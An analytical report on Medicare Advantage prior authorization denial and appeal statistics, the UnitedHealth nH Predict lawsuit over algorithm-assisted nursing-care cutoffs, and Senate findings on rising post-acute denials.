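In 2024 UnitedHealth, Humana and Elevance each denied about 13 requests per 100 members, although their denial rates were 12.8%, 5.8% and 4.2% respectively. The rates differed because UnitedHealth received only 1.0 request per member, against 2.2 at Humana and 3.0 at Elevance. An insurer that requires approval for many services it almost always approves will have a low denial rate without refusing any less care. Humana's requests fell from 3.1 per member in 2023 to 2.2 in 2024 while its denial rate rose from 3.5% to 5.8%, but its denials per member rose by less than a fifth.

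Centene is the exception. It received 2.9 requests per member and denied 12.3% of them, or about 36 denials per 100 members. It also had the highest overturn rate, 95.5%, up from 93.6% the year before. These figures could mean that Centene has left a known fault in its first reviews, or that it gives in to almost anyone who appeals.

Kaiser had the lowest overturn rate in 2024, 51.0%, although its members appealed only 1.6% of denials. If only the strongest cases are appealed when appeals are rare, Kaiser's overturn rate should have been among the highest. This suggests that differences in which denials get appealed cannot explain all of the variation between insurers, but the evidence is weak because Kaiser is unusual in running its own hospitals.

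### Why the 2025 figures look different

Federal rules now require insurers to post prior authorization rates on their own websites. KFF collected the first year of these rates in August 2026 and found a denial rate of 12% and an overturn rate of 67% for Medicare Advantage in 2025. The 2024 figures were 7.7% and 80.7%, but the two sets of figures differ in too many ways to safely conclude that insurers became stricter, either at the first decision or on appeal.

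The biggest problem is probably that KFF weighted insurers' reversal rates by membership, because insurers had to post percentages but not counts. Suppose two insurers have equally many members. One hears 9,000 appeals and reverses 90% of them, and the other hears 1,000 and reverses 40%. Together they reverse 85% of appeals, but the average weighted by membership is 65%. Kaiser, with few appeals and an overturn rate of 40% in 2025, would pull KFF's average down the same way.

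The 12% and the 67% also cover only standard requests, since insurers did not have to publish appeal results for urgent ones. Many hospital patients waiting for a nursing bed may be in the urgent group. KFF's sample covers six large insurers with 69% of all members, while the older series covers nearly the whole programme. CMS has told insurers to combine all levels of appeal in the new figure, including outside review. It seems to have added that instruction only in early 2026, so some insurers may have counted only their own decisions.

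Comparisons within the 2025 data avoid the weighting problem. Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials for the third year in a row.

### Nursing and rehabilitation requests in June 2024

The inspector general's figures on post-acute care for June 2024 come from 19 insurers that covered 29.3 million people, or 86% of Medicare Advantage members. These insurers denied about 13,500 of 109,400 requests for skilled nursing care. Patients and providers appealed 2,445 of the denials, and the insurers reversed 2,313 of those, or 95%, which is the best-known overturn rate in this field. The counts appear in Awesome Capital's *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today article.

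UnitedHealth received 42% of those appeals and reversed 99.7% of them, so it upheld about three denials that month. Healthcare Dive reported that UnitedHealth largely drove the high overall rate. But based on the counts, the other 18 insurers still reversed about 91% of their appeals.

Half of the skilled nursing requests went to naviHealth, a contractor that UnitedHealth Group owns and other insurers also hire. According to HHS OIG, naviHealth denied 14% of them, while insurers that reviewed requests themselves denied 11% and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. UnitedHealth says that medical directors, not AI, make these decisions (Snowbeck, 2026, *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*). If naviHealth had denied requests at the insurers' own rate of 11%, about 1,600 more would have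 been approved that month. Whether they should have been approved depends on whether naviHealth's patients were similar to the rest, which cannot be determined from the published figures.

The other study, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covered inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals, which treat patients with several serious conditions for an average of 25 days or more. According to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, naviHealth denied 68% of rehabilitation requests and 73% of long-term care hospital requests. Across all 19 insurers, the services with the highest denial rates had the lowest overturn rates. Long-term care hospitals had an even higher denial rate than rehabilitation (65% against 54%) and an even lower overturn rate (36% against 43%).

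The table applies the limits on the wrong-denial share to these figures, on the assumption that every appeal ruling was correct.

| | Denial rate | Overturn rate | Lowest possible wrong-denial share | Highest possible wrong-denial share | Reversed denials per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% | 0.7 |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 12% | 95% | 17% | 99% | 2.1 |
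| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 43% | 13% | 82% | 7.2 |
| Long-term care hospitals | 65% | 36% | 13% | 77% | 8.4 |

At least 17% of the skilled nursing denials were wrong, as were at least 9% of all denials in 2024. O'Reilly's *How Medicare Advantage plans wrongly deny prior auth requests* reports that 13% of the denied requests in a random sample the inspector general checked in 2022 met Medicare's coverage rules. That share is near the bottom of the range for all services.

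The last column reverses the usual ranking. Insurers denied and then approved about seven of every 100 requests for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with two of every 100 for skilled nursing. If patients who were wrongly denied are at least as likely to appeal as those rightly denied, wrong denials could still make up as many as 23 of every 100 rehabilitation requests and 12 of every 100 skilled nursing requests.

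A low overturn rate might mean that most of the denials were right. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, cited an earlier inspector general estimate that traditional Medicare paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion in 2013 for care that was not reasonable and necessary. If hospitals often request rehabilitation for patients who do not qualify, insurers should deny many requests and uphold many of those denials on appeal. But insurers would also uphold many denials if both the initial reviewers and the appeal reviewers read the rules too strictly.

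Overturn rates evidently vary by service, even within one company. CVS Health denied 80% of long-term care hospital requests and reversed only 10% of the denials that people appealed. In the same month, it denied 51% of rehabilitation requests and reversed more than 80% of appealed denials. Rates also vary between companies for the same service. Humana overturned 14% of appealed rehabilitation denials, while Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan overturned 86%. A national average for a service therefore combines very different practices.

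Comparing for-profit and nonprofit plans bears more directly on whether insurers tune automated decisions against their members. For-profit plans denied 13% of skilled nursing requests and nonprofit plans 8%, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. LeadingAge represents providers of care for older people, which lose money when insurers deny care. The inspector general wrote that financial incentives "may be partially driving" the higher rates. That is a fair reading, although for-profit plans may also have different members, and nonprofit plans have reasons to save money too.

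Insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care for people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11% for everyone else. Some insurers said that these patients could return to their nursing home and receive occasional nursing visits or outpatient therapy there. Others said that some residents, such as those with severe cognitive impairment, could not "meaningfully participate" in daily therapy. LeadingAge suspects that the reason is cost, because the insurer pays for the whole skilled nursing stay. These explanations all describe a policy towards a group of patients, so random error probably doesn't explain the gap. Whether the policy is wrong depends on how many residents could have benefited from the care and whether reviewers checked this.

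### Would more appeals have succeeded?

If the people with the strongest cases appeal first, each additional group of appellants should win less often than the last. KFF's data allow a rough test of this because the appeal rate rose. KFF found that in 2022 people appealed 9.9% of 3.4 million denials (about 337,000) and insurers overturned 83.2% of those (about 280,000). In 2024 there were about 472,000 appeals and 381,000 reversals. Appeals rose by about 135,000 and reversals by about 100,000, roughly three quarters as many.

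The additional appeals succeeded somewhat less often than those of 2022, as expected if people with stronger cases are more likely to appeal, but most still succeeded. If few strong cases had been left at an appeal rate of 10%, the success rate of further appeals should have dropped much more. Many people who accepted a denial in 2022 would probably have won on appeal.

The pool of denials also changed, which weakens this test. Insurers issued 700,000 more denials in 2024 than in 2022. At the old appeal rate, these would have produced about 69,000 more appeals, or half of the increase. Only the other half reflects a greater readiness to appeal. The share of denials that were full refusals also fell, from 81% in 2023 to 73% in 2024. The rest were partial approvals, and people who receive one may have a different chance of winning an appeal.

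Comparing 2022 with 2023 avoids the first problem, since denials fell by about 200,000 while appeals rose by about 38,000. Reversals rose by about 26,000, or 68% of the increase in appeals. But the missing Anthem contracts weaken this comparison, and the difference between two rounded totals is sensitive to small errors.

The appeal rate rose by less than two percentage points between 2022 and 2024, so even a clean result would apply only to people who were close to appealing. The three-quarters figure suggests that most of the next 100,000 appeals would succeed, but it doesn't support the same expectation for millions more.

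### Late documents and changes in the patient

AHIP objected mainly that the inspector general's studies did not include the reasons for the denials or the reversals. It said insurers deny some requests for reasons unrelated to medical need, because the facility is outside their network or the plan excludes the service. It also said reversals often follow when a doctor's office sends information missing from the original request (reported in Connole, 2026, *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*).

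AHIP is right that the data cannot rule out missing documents as the reason for the reversals, but it gave no figure for how often this happens. Missing documents would also have to explain why insurers reversed 95% of skilled nursing denials but only 43% of rehabilitation denials, when hospitals send both kinds of request and draw on the same kinds of records. Perhaps rehabilitation cases more often depend on medical judgement, which an extra document would not change. Missing documents may then explain the skilled nursing reversals, but it would still be unclear why insurers denied so many patients a nursing bed before they had the records.

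Miranda Yaver, who studies health policy at the University of Pittsburgh, told Connole that billing code errors or a change in the patient's condition could also explain a reversal. A hospital patient's condition could realistically change during an appeal, since appeals over skilled nursing took about six days on average and 17% of appellants waited ten days or more. A patient who seemed able to go home on Monday may have fallen by Friday, in which case both the denial and the reversal would have been right when the insurer made them. Yaver wants insurers to state a reason for every reversal so that investigators can separate such cases from bad denials.

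### The incentive to concede

As KFF noted, losing before the outside reviewer hurts a plan's star ratings, so an insurer might reverse a denial it still believes is correct. A simple calculation shows when reversing would benefit the insurer.

Let *C* be what the care costs the insurer, *S* the additional cost of losing before the outside reviewer, and *p* the chance of losing. Conceding costs *C*. Upholding the denial costs *p* × (*C* + *S*) on average. The insurer saves money by conceding when:

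*p* > *C* / (*C* + *S*)

Suppose *S* is $20,000, an invented figure, and the cost of care is traditional Medicare's average payment. The insurer would then concede a skilled nursing case ($16,000) if it saw more than a 44% chance of losing. The threshold would be 55% for rehabilitation ($24,000) and 68% for a long-term care hospital ($43,000), so the insurer would concede cheaper care more readily. Actual overturn rates also fall as care gets more expensive, so price could explain some of the difference between 95% and 36%, even if the first decisions were equally good for all three services.

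But the same calculation limits how far concessions can excuse the denials. An insurer that concedes because it expects to lose presumably knows that the patient has a good case. *S* would have to exceed nine times the cost of care, or $144,000 for a nursing stay, for an insurer to concede when it has only a 10% chance of losing. The damage to a plan's rating might conceivably be worth that much, but there is no public estimate. If concessions accounted for half of the skilled nursing reversals, and those denials were correct, the lower limit on the wrong-denial share would fall from 17% to about 9%.

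Comparing Medicare Advantage with markets that lack automatic outside review partly tests whether that review leads insurers to reverse denials. Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025 but only 54% in the marketplace, which fits that explanation. However, UnitedHealth overturned 81% in Medicaid, where no other large insurer with comparable figures exceeded 48%, so something besides the threat of automatic review must lead it to reverse so many denials there. Neither case is decisive, because the members and services differ between these markets.

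Some members of Congress want to penalise insurers whose denials are overturned too often on appeal. An insurer could respond by making better first decisions or by upholding more of its denials on appeal. In the second case, the penalty would lower the overturn rate but leave more patients dependent on the outside reviewer.

### Traditional Medicare as a comparison

Traditional Medicare also uses prior authorization, but only for a few services. In 2022 it denied 27.6% of about 261,000 requests, almost four times the Medicare Advantage rate. Providers and patients appealed 6.4% of the denials, and reviewers overturned 28.7% of the appealed denials, compared with 83.2% in Medicare Advantage.

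CMS chose these services because it already suspected overuse. The list includes eyelid surgery, botulinum toxin injections and vein treatments, which are often cosmetic, along with repeated non-emergency ambulance rides and certain medical equipment. A programme that reviews only suspicious requests should deny many of them, and those denials should often be right. Medicare Advantage plans require approval for a much wider range of care, including hospital and nursing stays, so comparing the two doesn't by itself show that government reviewers make better decisions.

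The average also hides large differences:

| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | Denial rate | Appeal rate | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated ambulance transport | 36.8% | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Hospital outpatient services | 21.4% | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Medical equipment and supplies | 33.1% | 1.5% | 63.9% |

Ambulance rides and outpatient services account for about nine in ten of the appeals, so the overall overturn rate of 28.7% mostly reflects those two categories. The overturn rate for medical equipment was 63.9%, much closer to the Medicare Advantage figures, but people appealed only 1.5% of those denials. Suppliers may have appealed only when they had very strong cases, which could explain both the high overturn rate and the low appeal rate.

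The comparison counts against the argument that incomplete requests inevitably lead to an overturn rate above 80%. Traditional Medicare also requires documents, and its providers presumably forget some of them too, yet most of its appeals fail. This evidence would be weaker if providers in traditional Medicare usually correct an incomplete request by sending a new one, because those cases would then never reach an appeal. A proper test would compare the same service under both systems. In January 2026 CMS began testing prior authorization with AI and similar tools for more traditional Medicare services in six states, but the test does not cover nursing or rehabilitation stays.

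### How insurers and CMS responded

Besides AHIP's, the main industry reply came from the Better Medicare Alliance (2026), which represents Medicare Advantage plans. It said that the data were from 2024 and that insurers had since eliminated 6.5 million prior authorizations across all markets, including more than 15% of those in Medicare Advantage. These cuts may spare patients and doctors a good deal of work, but their effect on wrongful denials depends on which requirements insurers dropped. If they dropped requirements for services they nearly always approved, the same patients will still be denied, and the denial rate will rise.

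CVS told Becker's that it reviews requests promptly and offers a clear appeals process, and that prior authorization works well when providers send clinical information on time. UnitedHealth did not comment on the studies when they came out, Snowbeck reported. It had announced a month earlier that it would drop prior authorization for 30% of the services that required it.

The inspector general's reports were more cautious than many of the headlines. They concluded that "some enrollees" had initially failed to get necessary care, since the reversals give only a lower limit and support no stronger conclusion. They also acknowledged that the data could not show whether any particular denial was inappropriate. The reports suggested that, without any wish to deny care, contractors may follow different procedures from the insurers that hire them, or interpret Medicare's coverage rules differently,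 according to TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*. If this explains the reversals, the 97% overturn rate for naviHealth measures how often an insurer disagrees with its own contractor, and the insurer can end the disagreement by changing its instructions or its contractor.

The inspector general asked CMS to collect data on individual requests, including the service and the contractor, and to investigate why denial and overturn rates vary so much. It also asked CMS to fix whatever is going wrong in the first reviews of skilled nursing requests. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed. The inspector general still lists the two recommendations from the rehabilitation study as unimplemented, with an update due on 7 December 2026. It also plans to examine a sample of post-acute case files itself.

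## The lawsuit over nH Predict and its 90 percent error claim

NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth contractor whose skilled nursing denials insurers reversed in 97% of appeals, also developed nH Predict, a program that forecasts how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility. Many people know the program for its supposed 90% error rate, a figure from *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit that patients and their families filed in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. Posts marked "BREAKING" spread the figure again in September 2026, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026).

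Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his nursing care from 1 to 20 July, then told him more days were not medically necessary. His family appealed, lost, and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later, according to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024).

### What each side says the program does

The plaintiffs say that nH Predict estimates a patient's needs, length of stay and discharge date by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. They allege that UnitedHealth stops paying on the predicted discharge date, whatever the patient's doctors think, and refuses to cover the stay at all if the program predicts that the patient doesn't need it.

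UnitedHealth Group calls nH Predict a "care support tool". The company's fullest description is in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which it filed with sworn statements from its staff. In one, Allysia Druga, a vice president at naviHealth, says that besides length of stay, the program estimates how much function a patient will regain, how much help they will need at home and how likely they are to return to hospital. Staff can then arrange home care or order safety equipment before the patient leaves.

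In Druga's account, about 1,500 care coordinators, who are nurses and therapists, follow patients during their stays. A coordinator can approve more days but cannot refuse them. If she can't establish that the patient still meets Medicare's criteria, she refers the case to one of NaviHealth's roughly 122 medical directors, a physician who makes the decision.

Druga adds that nH Predict helps to set the dates on which coordinators review each patient, although the coordinator has the final say over the schedule. So even on UnitedHealth's account, the program can affect how early and how often staff consider ending payment. Suppose, for illustration, that each review has a 5% chance of wrongly ending coverage. A patient reviewed twice then has about a 10% chance of wrongly losing coverage, and a patient reviewed five times has about a 23% chance. A program that never denies anything could therefore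 still change the number of wrong denials. EviCore's approve-only algorithm has a similar indirect effect.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what happens between the forecast and the denial. "Only physicians deny" could describe either a doctor who examines the whole file and ignores the forecast or one who signs because the forecast date has arrived.

### Where the numbers came from

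The plaintiffs use three percentages, and none of them measures nH Predict.

| Figure | Source in the amended complaint | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% of denials reversed | None; the plaintiffs plead it "upon information and belief" | "Patient claim denials", with no insurer, program or year |
| Over 80% of denials reversed | A senator's statement at a 2023 hearing | Prior authorization across Medicare Advantage |
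| About 0.2% of denials appealed | A KFF study of 2021 | Plans in the Affordable Care Act marketplace |

Lawyers write "upon information and belief" when their clients think something is true but do not know it first-hand. This is normal at the start of a lawsuit, since the insurer holds the records. But the amended complaint qualifies the 90% figure this way only in paragraph 47. Its first paragraph describes an AI model "that Defendants know has a 90% error rate", and most people who repeat the claim use that version.

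The figure of over 80% has better support because it matches KFF's data for the whole Medicare Advantage market. But those data cover every insurer and every service that needs prior authorization, most of which don't involve nH Predict.

The 0.2% appeal rate comes from the wrong market, the Affordable Care Act marketplace, which mostly insures people too young for Medicare. In Medicare Advantage, people appealed 10.6% of prior authorization denials in the same year, about fifty times the marketplace rate. Even that figure does not quite fit the lawsuit, because most of the plaintiffs complain that UnitedHealth ended a stay early, and those decisions go through a separate fast-track appeal that the prior authorization figures do not cover.

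A very low appeal rate makes the alleged scheme look more profitable, but it also weakens the plaintiffs' evidence that the denials were wrong. If people appealed 0.2% of denials and won 90% of those appeals, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. With the Medicare Advantage appeal rate of 10.6% and the same win rate, the lower limit would be 9.5%, which would have given the plaintiffs a stronger argument that denials were wrong.

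### Why 90% would not be an error rate

Even if the evidence eventually confirms that patients win 90% of appeals against denials involving nH Predict, that figure would not be the program's error rate. Suppose the program makes forecasts for 1,000 patients, and UnitedHealth ends coverage early for 200 of them. Twenty appeal and 18 win. Patients have then won 90% of appeals, but reviewers have found errors in only 9% of the denials, affecting 1.8% of all 1,000 patients, and nobody has checked the other 180 denials.

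None of these percentages measures the accuracy of the forecasts. A forecast of 17 days is usually off by some number of days, so a fair test would compare predicted stays with the time patients actually needed. An appeal reviewer instead decides whether the patient needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that in practice only a nursing facility can provide.

An accurate forecast could therefore lead to many wrong denials. Suppose the program correctly predicts the median stay for patients like Lokken. Half of them will stay longer. If those longer stays are medically necessary, an insurer that stops paying for everyone at the median will wrongly cut off half of these patients. The fault would then lie in the insurer's rule. The plaintiffs' phrase "90% error rate" implies that the software is at fault, although their case is about how UnitedHealth used it.

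Another allegation in the amended complaint makes the 90% harder to interpret. The plaintiffs believe that when a patient's appeal reaches an administrative law judge, UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay so that no case reaches the next level. Their 90% includes reversals at the judge's level. If they are right, some of those reversals happened because UnitedHealth chose not to fight, which makes them weaker evidence that the original denials were wrong.

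By the plaintiffs' account, Lokken and four others (Glennette Kell, Darlene Buckner, Carol Clemens and Frank Perry) won two appeals between them and lost at least ten. These results don't show the general success rate, because patients who win have less reason to sue. But Buckner won her appeal against a refusal to authorize care in advance, while nearly all the losses were over stays that UnitedHealth had cut short. Appeals against early cut-offs may succeed much less often than the prior authorization figures suggest.

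A denial upheld on appeal may still be wrong, even though a count of reversals would treat it as correct. When an outside reviewer upheld the decision to end Clemens's coverage in December 2023, she could not eat solid food or walk without help, according to the plaintiffs. She went home on 3 January, fell three days later, and was in an emergency room with bleeding around the brain by 9 January.

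### UnitedHealth's reply to the figures

UnitedHealth Group denied the complaint's paragraph containing the 90% figure in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September. The company said it lacked the knowledge to respond about unidentified denials, particularly because the figure "appears to relate to market-wide data" that go beyond its own plans. That reading is reasonable because the sentence with the figure names no insurer, but the market-wide origin is UnitedHealth's guess, since the plaintiffs gave no source.

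UnitedHealth also denied that the figure of over 80% applied to its own prior authorization denials. It may be right about all services combined, but the inspector general found that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the skilled nursing denials that people appealed in June 2024. The plaintiffs' 90% may therefore have been too low for that service and month. The 90% figure would still be a poor measure of nH Predict, because UnitedHealth says naviHealth no longer used the program for those decisions.

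### Was the program involved in the denials that people appealed?

Druga swore that naviHealth stopped running nH Predict reports for prior authorization in May 2023, and that it uses the program only for skilled nursing facilities, not for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term care hospitals. The program's data come entirely from skilled nursing stays.

The inspector general's post-acute figures are for prior authorization in June 2024, a year after the change. If Druga is right, those decisions were made without nH Predict, so neither the 97% overturn rate nor naviHealth's high denial rates for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals show that the algorithm is faulty.

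This defence is stronger for the program than for the company. If naviHealth's staff denied those requests without nH Predict, something else must have caused the reversals, perhaps how the staff read Medicare's criteria, what instructions they followed or how hard they tried to get missing records. The deployer controls most of these. The high denial rates for rehabilitation also suggest that an insurer can refuse a lot of care without this program.

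Before May 2023, the program was used closer to the point of decision. Druga says in paragraph 22 of her statement that from 2019, the staff who screened requests ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request to a medical director. UnitedHealth's lawyers cited that paragraph when they told the court that medical directors had never based a prior authorization denial on the program, but the paragraph does not include that claim. Elsewhere Druga says, in the present tense, that naviHealth "does not use" the program to deny care. The doctors may well have ignored the reports before May 2023, but her statement does not establish that they did.

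The plaintiffs dispute UnitedHealth's account and allege that it used the program to refuse requests as well as to end stays. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March settled only a small part of this dispute, and only to decide which documents UnitedHealth must hand over. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins accepted that UnitedHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation or long-term care hospitals, because the plaintiffs had offered no evidence against Druga's statement. Elkins left until later in the case the larger question of whether the program makes coverage decisions.

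The best evidence about nH Predict would come from continued stays in skilled nursing facilities, where UnitedHealth agrees that coordinators still use it. An investigator would want each patient's forecast, the date UnitedHealth ended coverage and an independent judgement of whether the patient was ready to leave. If coverage ended close to the forecast date however quickly patients recovered, that would support the plaintiffs. UnitedHealth says that it offered the plaintiffs records for a random sample of the people they hope to represent, and that they never replied. The offer was meant to identify staff, but experts could also use such a sample to estimate how many denials were wrong.

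### What remains for the court to decide

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the case continue without requiring the plaintiffs to finish every appeal. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts survived. Both depend on the Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out what a plan promises its members. UnitedHealth's version promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care, so the question is whether they did or whether UnitedHealth let nH Predict decide.

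The case may therefore end without a ruling on how many denials were wrong. UnitedHealth could have broken its promise by letting a program make the decisions, even if every patient was ready to go home, and could have kept it if physicians made them, even if they were wrong most of the time. It is harder to say whether UnitedHealth kept its promise if a physician glanced at the file and signed what the forecast implied. The company promised decisions "based on the appropriateness of care", and a physician who did not consider the particular patient's care arguably did not make that kind of decision.

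The plaintiffs' main theory of damages also makes the number of wrong denials less important. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their plans, because the premium was meant to buy a review they did not get. UnitedHealth wants to answer with the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar customers from suing over a price a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs objected that UnitedHealth had raised this defence too late, but Elkins allowed it on 1 September 2026.

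### The discovery order of March 2026

Before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. UnitedHealth wanted discovery to begin with whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. Elkins refused in September 2025. The following March, she granted much of what the plaintiffs had asked for, including several kinds of evidence that could help distinguish deployer tuning from model error. The last column of the table gives the question each kind of document could help answer.

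| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold | Question for an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training for skilled nursing reviews since January 2017 | The same for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals | Did practice change when nH Predict arrived? |
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and expected benefits, and its developers' names | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines | Did its makers intend it to replace physicians' judgement? |
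| Projected savings on post-acute claims, including in papers on the purchase of naviHealth | Overall revenue, profits and company value | Did the company expect to save money by denying more? |
| Evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff | Could staff depart from the forecast? |
| The AI review board's documents on nH Predict and its members' names | Internal investigations of other algorithms | What did the company know, and did it act? |

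UnitedHealth argued that documents from before July 2019 were irrelevant because it had not yet started using nH Predict. Elkins replied that whether its practices changed at that point was directly relevant. She cited a Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

A jump like that can distinguish tuning from a steady background of errors. But according to Druga's statement, naviHealth began reviewing UnitedHealth's cases on 1 July 2019, the same day the program arrived. The contractor brought its own staff, training and procedures, any of which could have raised denials. May 2023 offers a cleaner test because naviHealth then stopped using the program for prior authorization but stayed on as the contractor, and new federal coverage rules did not take effect until January 2024. If skilled nursing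 denials fell noticeably in the months between, the reports had probably been influencing doctors. UnitedHealth's account would look much stronger if denials did not change.

The documents on savings need careful reading because better discharge planning could shorten stays and save money without harming anyone. UnitedHealth argued that trying to make a profit is not bad faith. A projection that assumed more denials before anyone had examined the patients would be much harder to explain.

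The evaluation records could show whether staff had to follow the forecast or could treat it as advice. UnitedHealth had offered the criteria for judging medical directors but not coordinators, arguing that coordinators cannot deny care. Elkins held that the coordinators' records were directly relevant. A coordinator can approve more days or refer the patient to someone who may refuse the extra days, so pressure on coordinators could raise denials without anyone instructing a doctor. The plaintiffs allege that coordinators were pressured to meet a target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast. Personnel files may not settle the question. Julie Karger, a UnitedHealth personnel director, told the court that the codes for employees' departures may record little more than "voluntary" or "involuntary".

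UnitedHealth is withholding the source code and data, so the plaintiffs' experts can't check directly for a bug or a badly chosen set of past patients. This makes model error harder to rule out. The experts may still find accuracy studies among the documents that discuss the program, and if they get both its forecasts and the actual lengths of stay, they could compare the two. The withholding matters little for the contract claim, because whether UnitedHealth broke a promise that physicians would decide does not depend on how good the software is.

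The review board's documents could show whether UnitedHealth inherited a fault and left it uncorrected. If the board saw that patients kept winning appeals against early cut-offs and changed nothing, UnitedHealth could no longer call the pattern an innocent error. If the board found that doctors regularly approved stays much longer than forecast, that would be good evidence for the company.

Elkins decided only that the documents were relevant and not too burdensome to produce, which is a much lower standard than proof. *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, treats the ruling as a sign that suits over AI denials are gaining ground, which may be true. UnitedHealth had already produced about 55,000 pages by February 2026. Elkins gave it 21 days to hand over the rest, then extended the deadline to 29 April,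 according to Hilton (2026), in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim*. UnitedHealth later asked for another short extension, which the plaintiffs did not oppose.

### Where the two cases stand

As of December 2026, the Minnesota case is still a proposed class action, and the court is not yet due to rule on whether the named plaintiffs may represent everyone in a similar position. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for class certification, gave UnitedHealth until March 2027 to respond, and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. These dates may have changed, because on 1 September Elkins gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and told both sides to propose further changes, and Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists a newer scheduling order from 18 September. Clemens,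 Perry and a third plaintiff, William Hull, have died since their lawyers amended the complaint in 2024, and their estates have replaced them.

To get a class certified, the plaintiffs will need to show that the main questions have the same answer for most class members. They say UnitedHealth used nH Predict systematically. If coordinators and doctors often departed from the forecast for reasons specific to each patient, it will be difficult to treat thousands of denials as one decision. The dispute over certification may therefore produce the first detailed public evidence of how much freedom staff had to depart from the forecast.

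Humana faces a similar proposed class action in Kentucky, *Barrows v. Humana*, over its use of the same program. The parties were still exchanging written arguments in 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *award damages to plaintiffs*, a list of health care lawsuits. If the patients were similar enough, researchers could use evidence from both cases to compare two insurers that used the same tool but could set their own rules for acting on its forecasts.

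## Internal documents, staff targets and contractor pay

The Minnesota plaintiffs are waiting for savings forecasts, staff evaluations and internal emails. Senate investigators and reporters obtained similar documents years earlier. Emails and minutes sometimes show what managers wanted when they chose a setting or what they knew about its effects, which an appeal record can't show because it starts after the denial.

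The largest collection of internal documents is in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' report *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), written by the staff of the subcommittee's Democratic majority. *Refusal of Recovery* draws on more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth Group's insurance arm), Humana and CVS, and on denial counts for 2019 to 2022 that the insurers had never had to publish. The staff chose which pages to quote, and any company's documents will include some embarrassing sentences in that many pages. The quotations therefore need the same caution as appealed denials, because both overrepresent the worst cases.

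### The rise in UnitedHealthcare's denials

UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. By the report's counts, annual denials rose from about 22,000 to nearly 75,000. The company's denial rate for all services rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, so the totals that insurers send to CMS would not have shown the change.

| Denial rate | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
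|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term care hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

The staff connect the ninefold rise for skilled nursing to naviHealth. An agenda from March 2021 announced that UnitedHealthcare was moving its Medicare post-acute work to the contractor, and 2022 was the first full year of the new arrangement. But the rate had already tripled between 2019 and 2020. Allysia Druga, the naviHealth vice president who gave evidence in the Minnesota case, dates the contractor's arrival to July 2019, which fits the early rise better. Both dates could be right if the work moved in stages. Either way, the rate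 then climbed for years, whereas switching on a program once should cause a single jump.

The tool, the contractor and the review procedures all changed within a short period, so the rise can't be attributed to the algorithm alone. Other rows of the table are also evidence against that explanation. UnitedHealthcare's denial rates rose by 28 percentage points for rehabilitation and 30 for long-term care hospitals, where it says it does not use nH Predict. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, yet in 2022 it denied skilled nursing requests half as often as UnitedHealthcare did.

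By Druga's account, naviHealth stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization in May 2023. A July 2026 letter from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) put UnitedHealthcare's skilled nursing denial rate for June 2024 at 12.9%, slightly above the 2022 rate, even though stricter federal coverage rules had taken effect in January 2024. Comparing one month with a full year is rough, but the result supports UnitedHealth's claim about the program.

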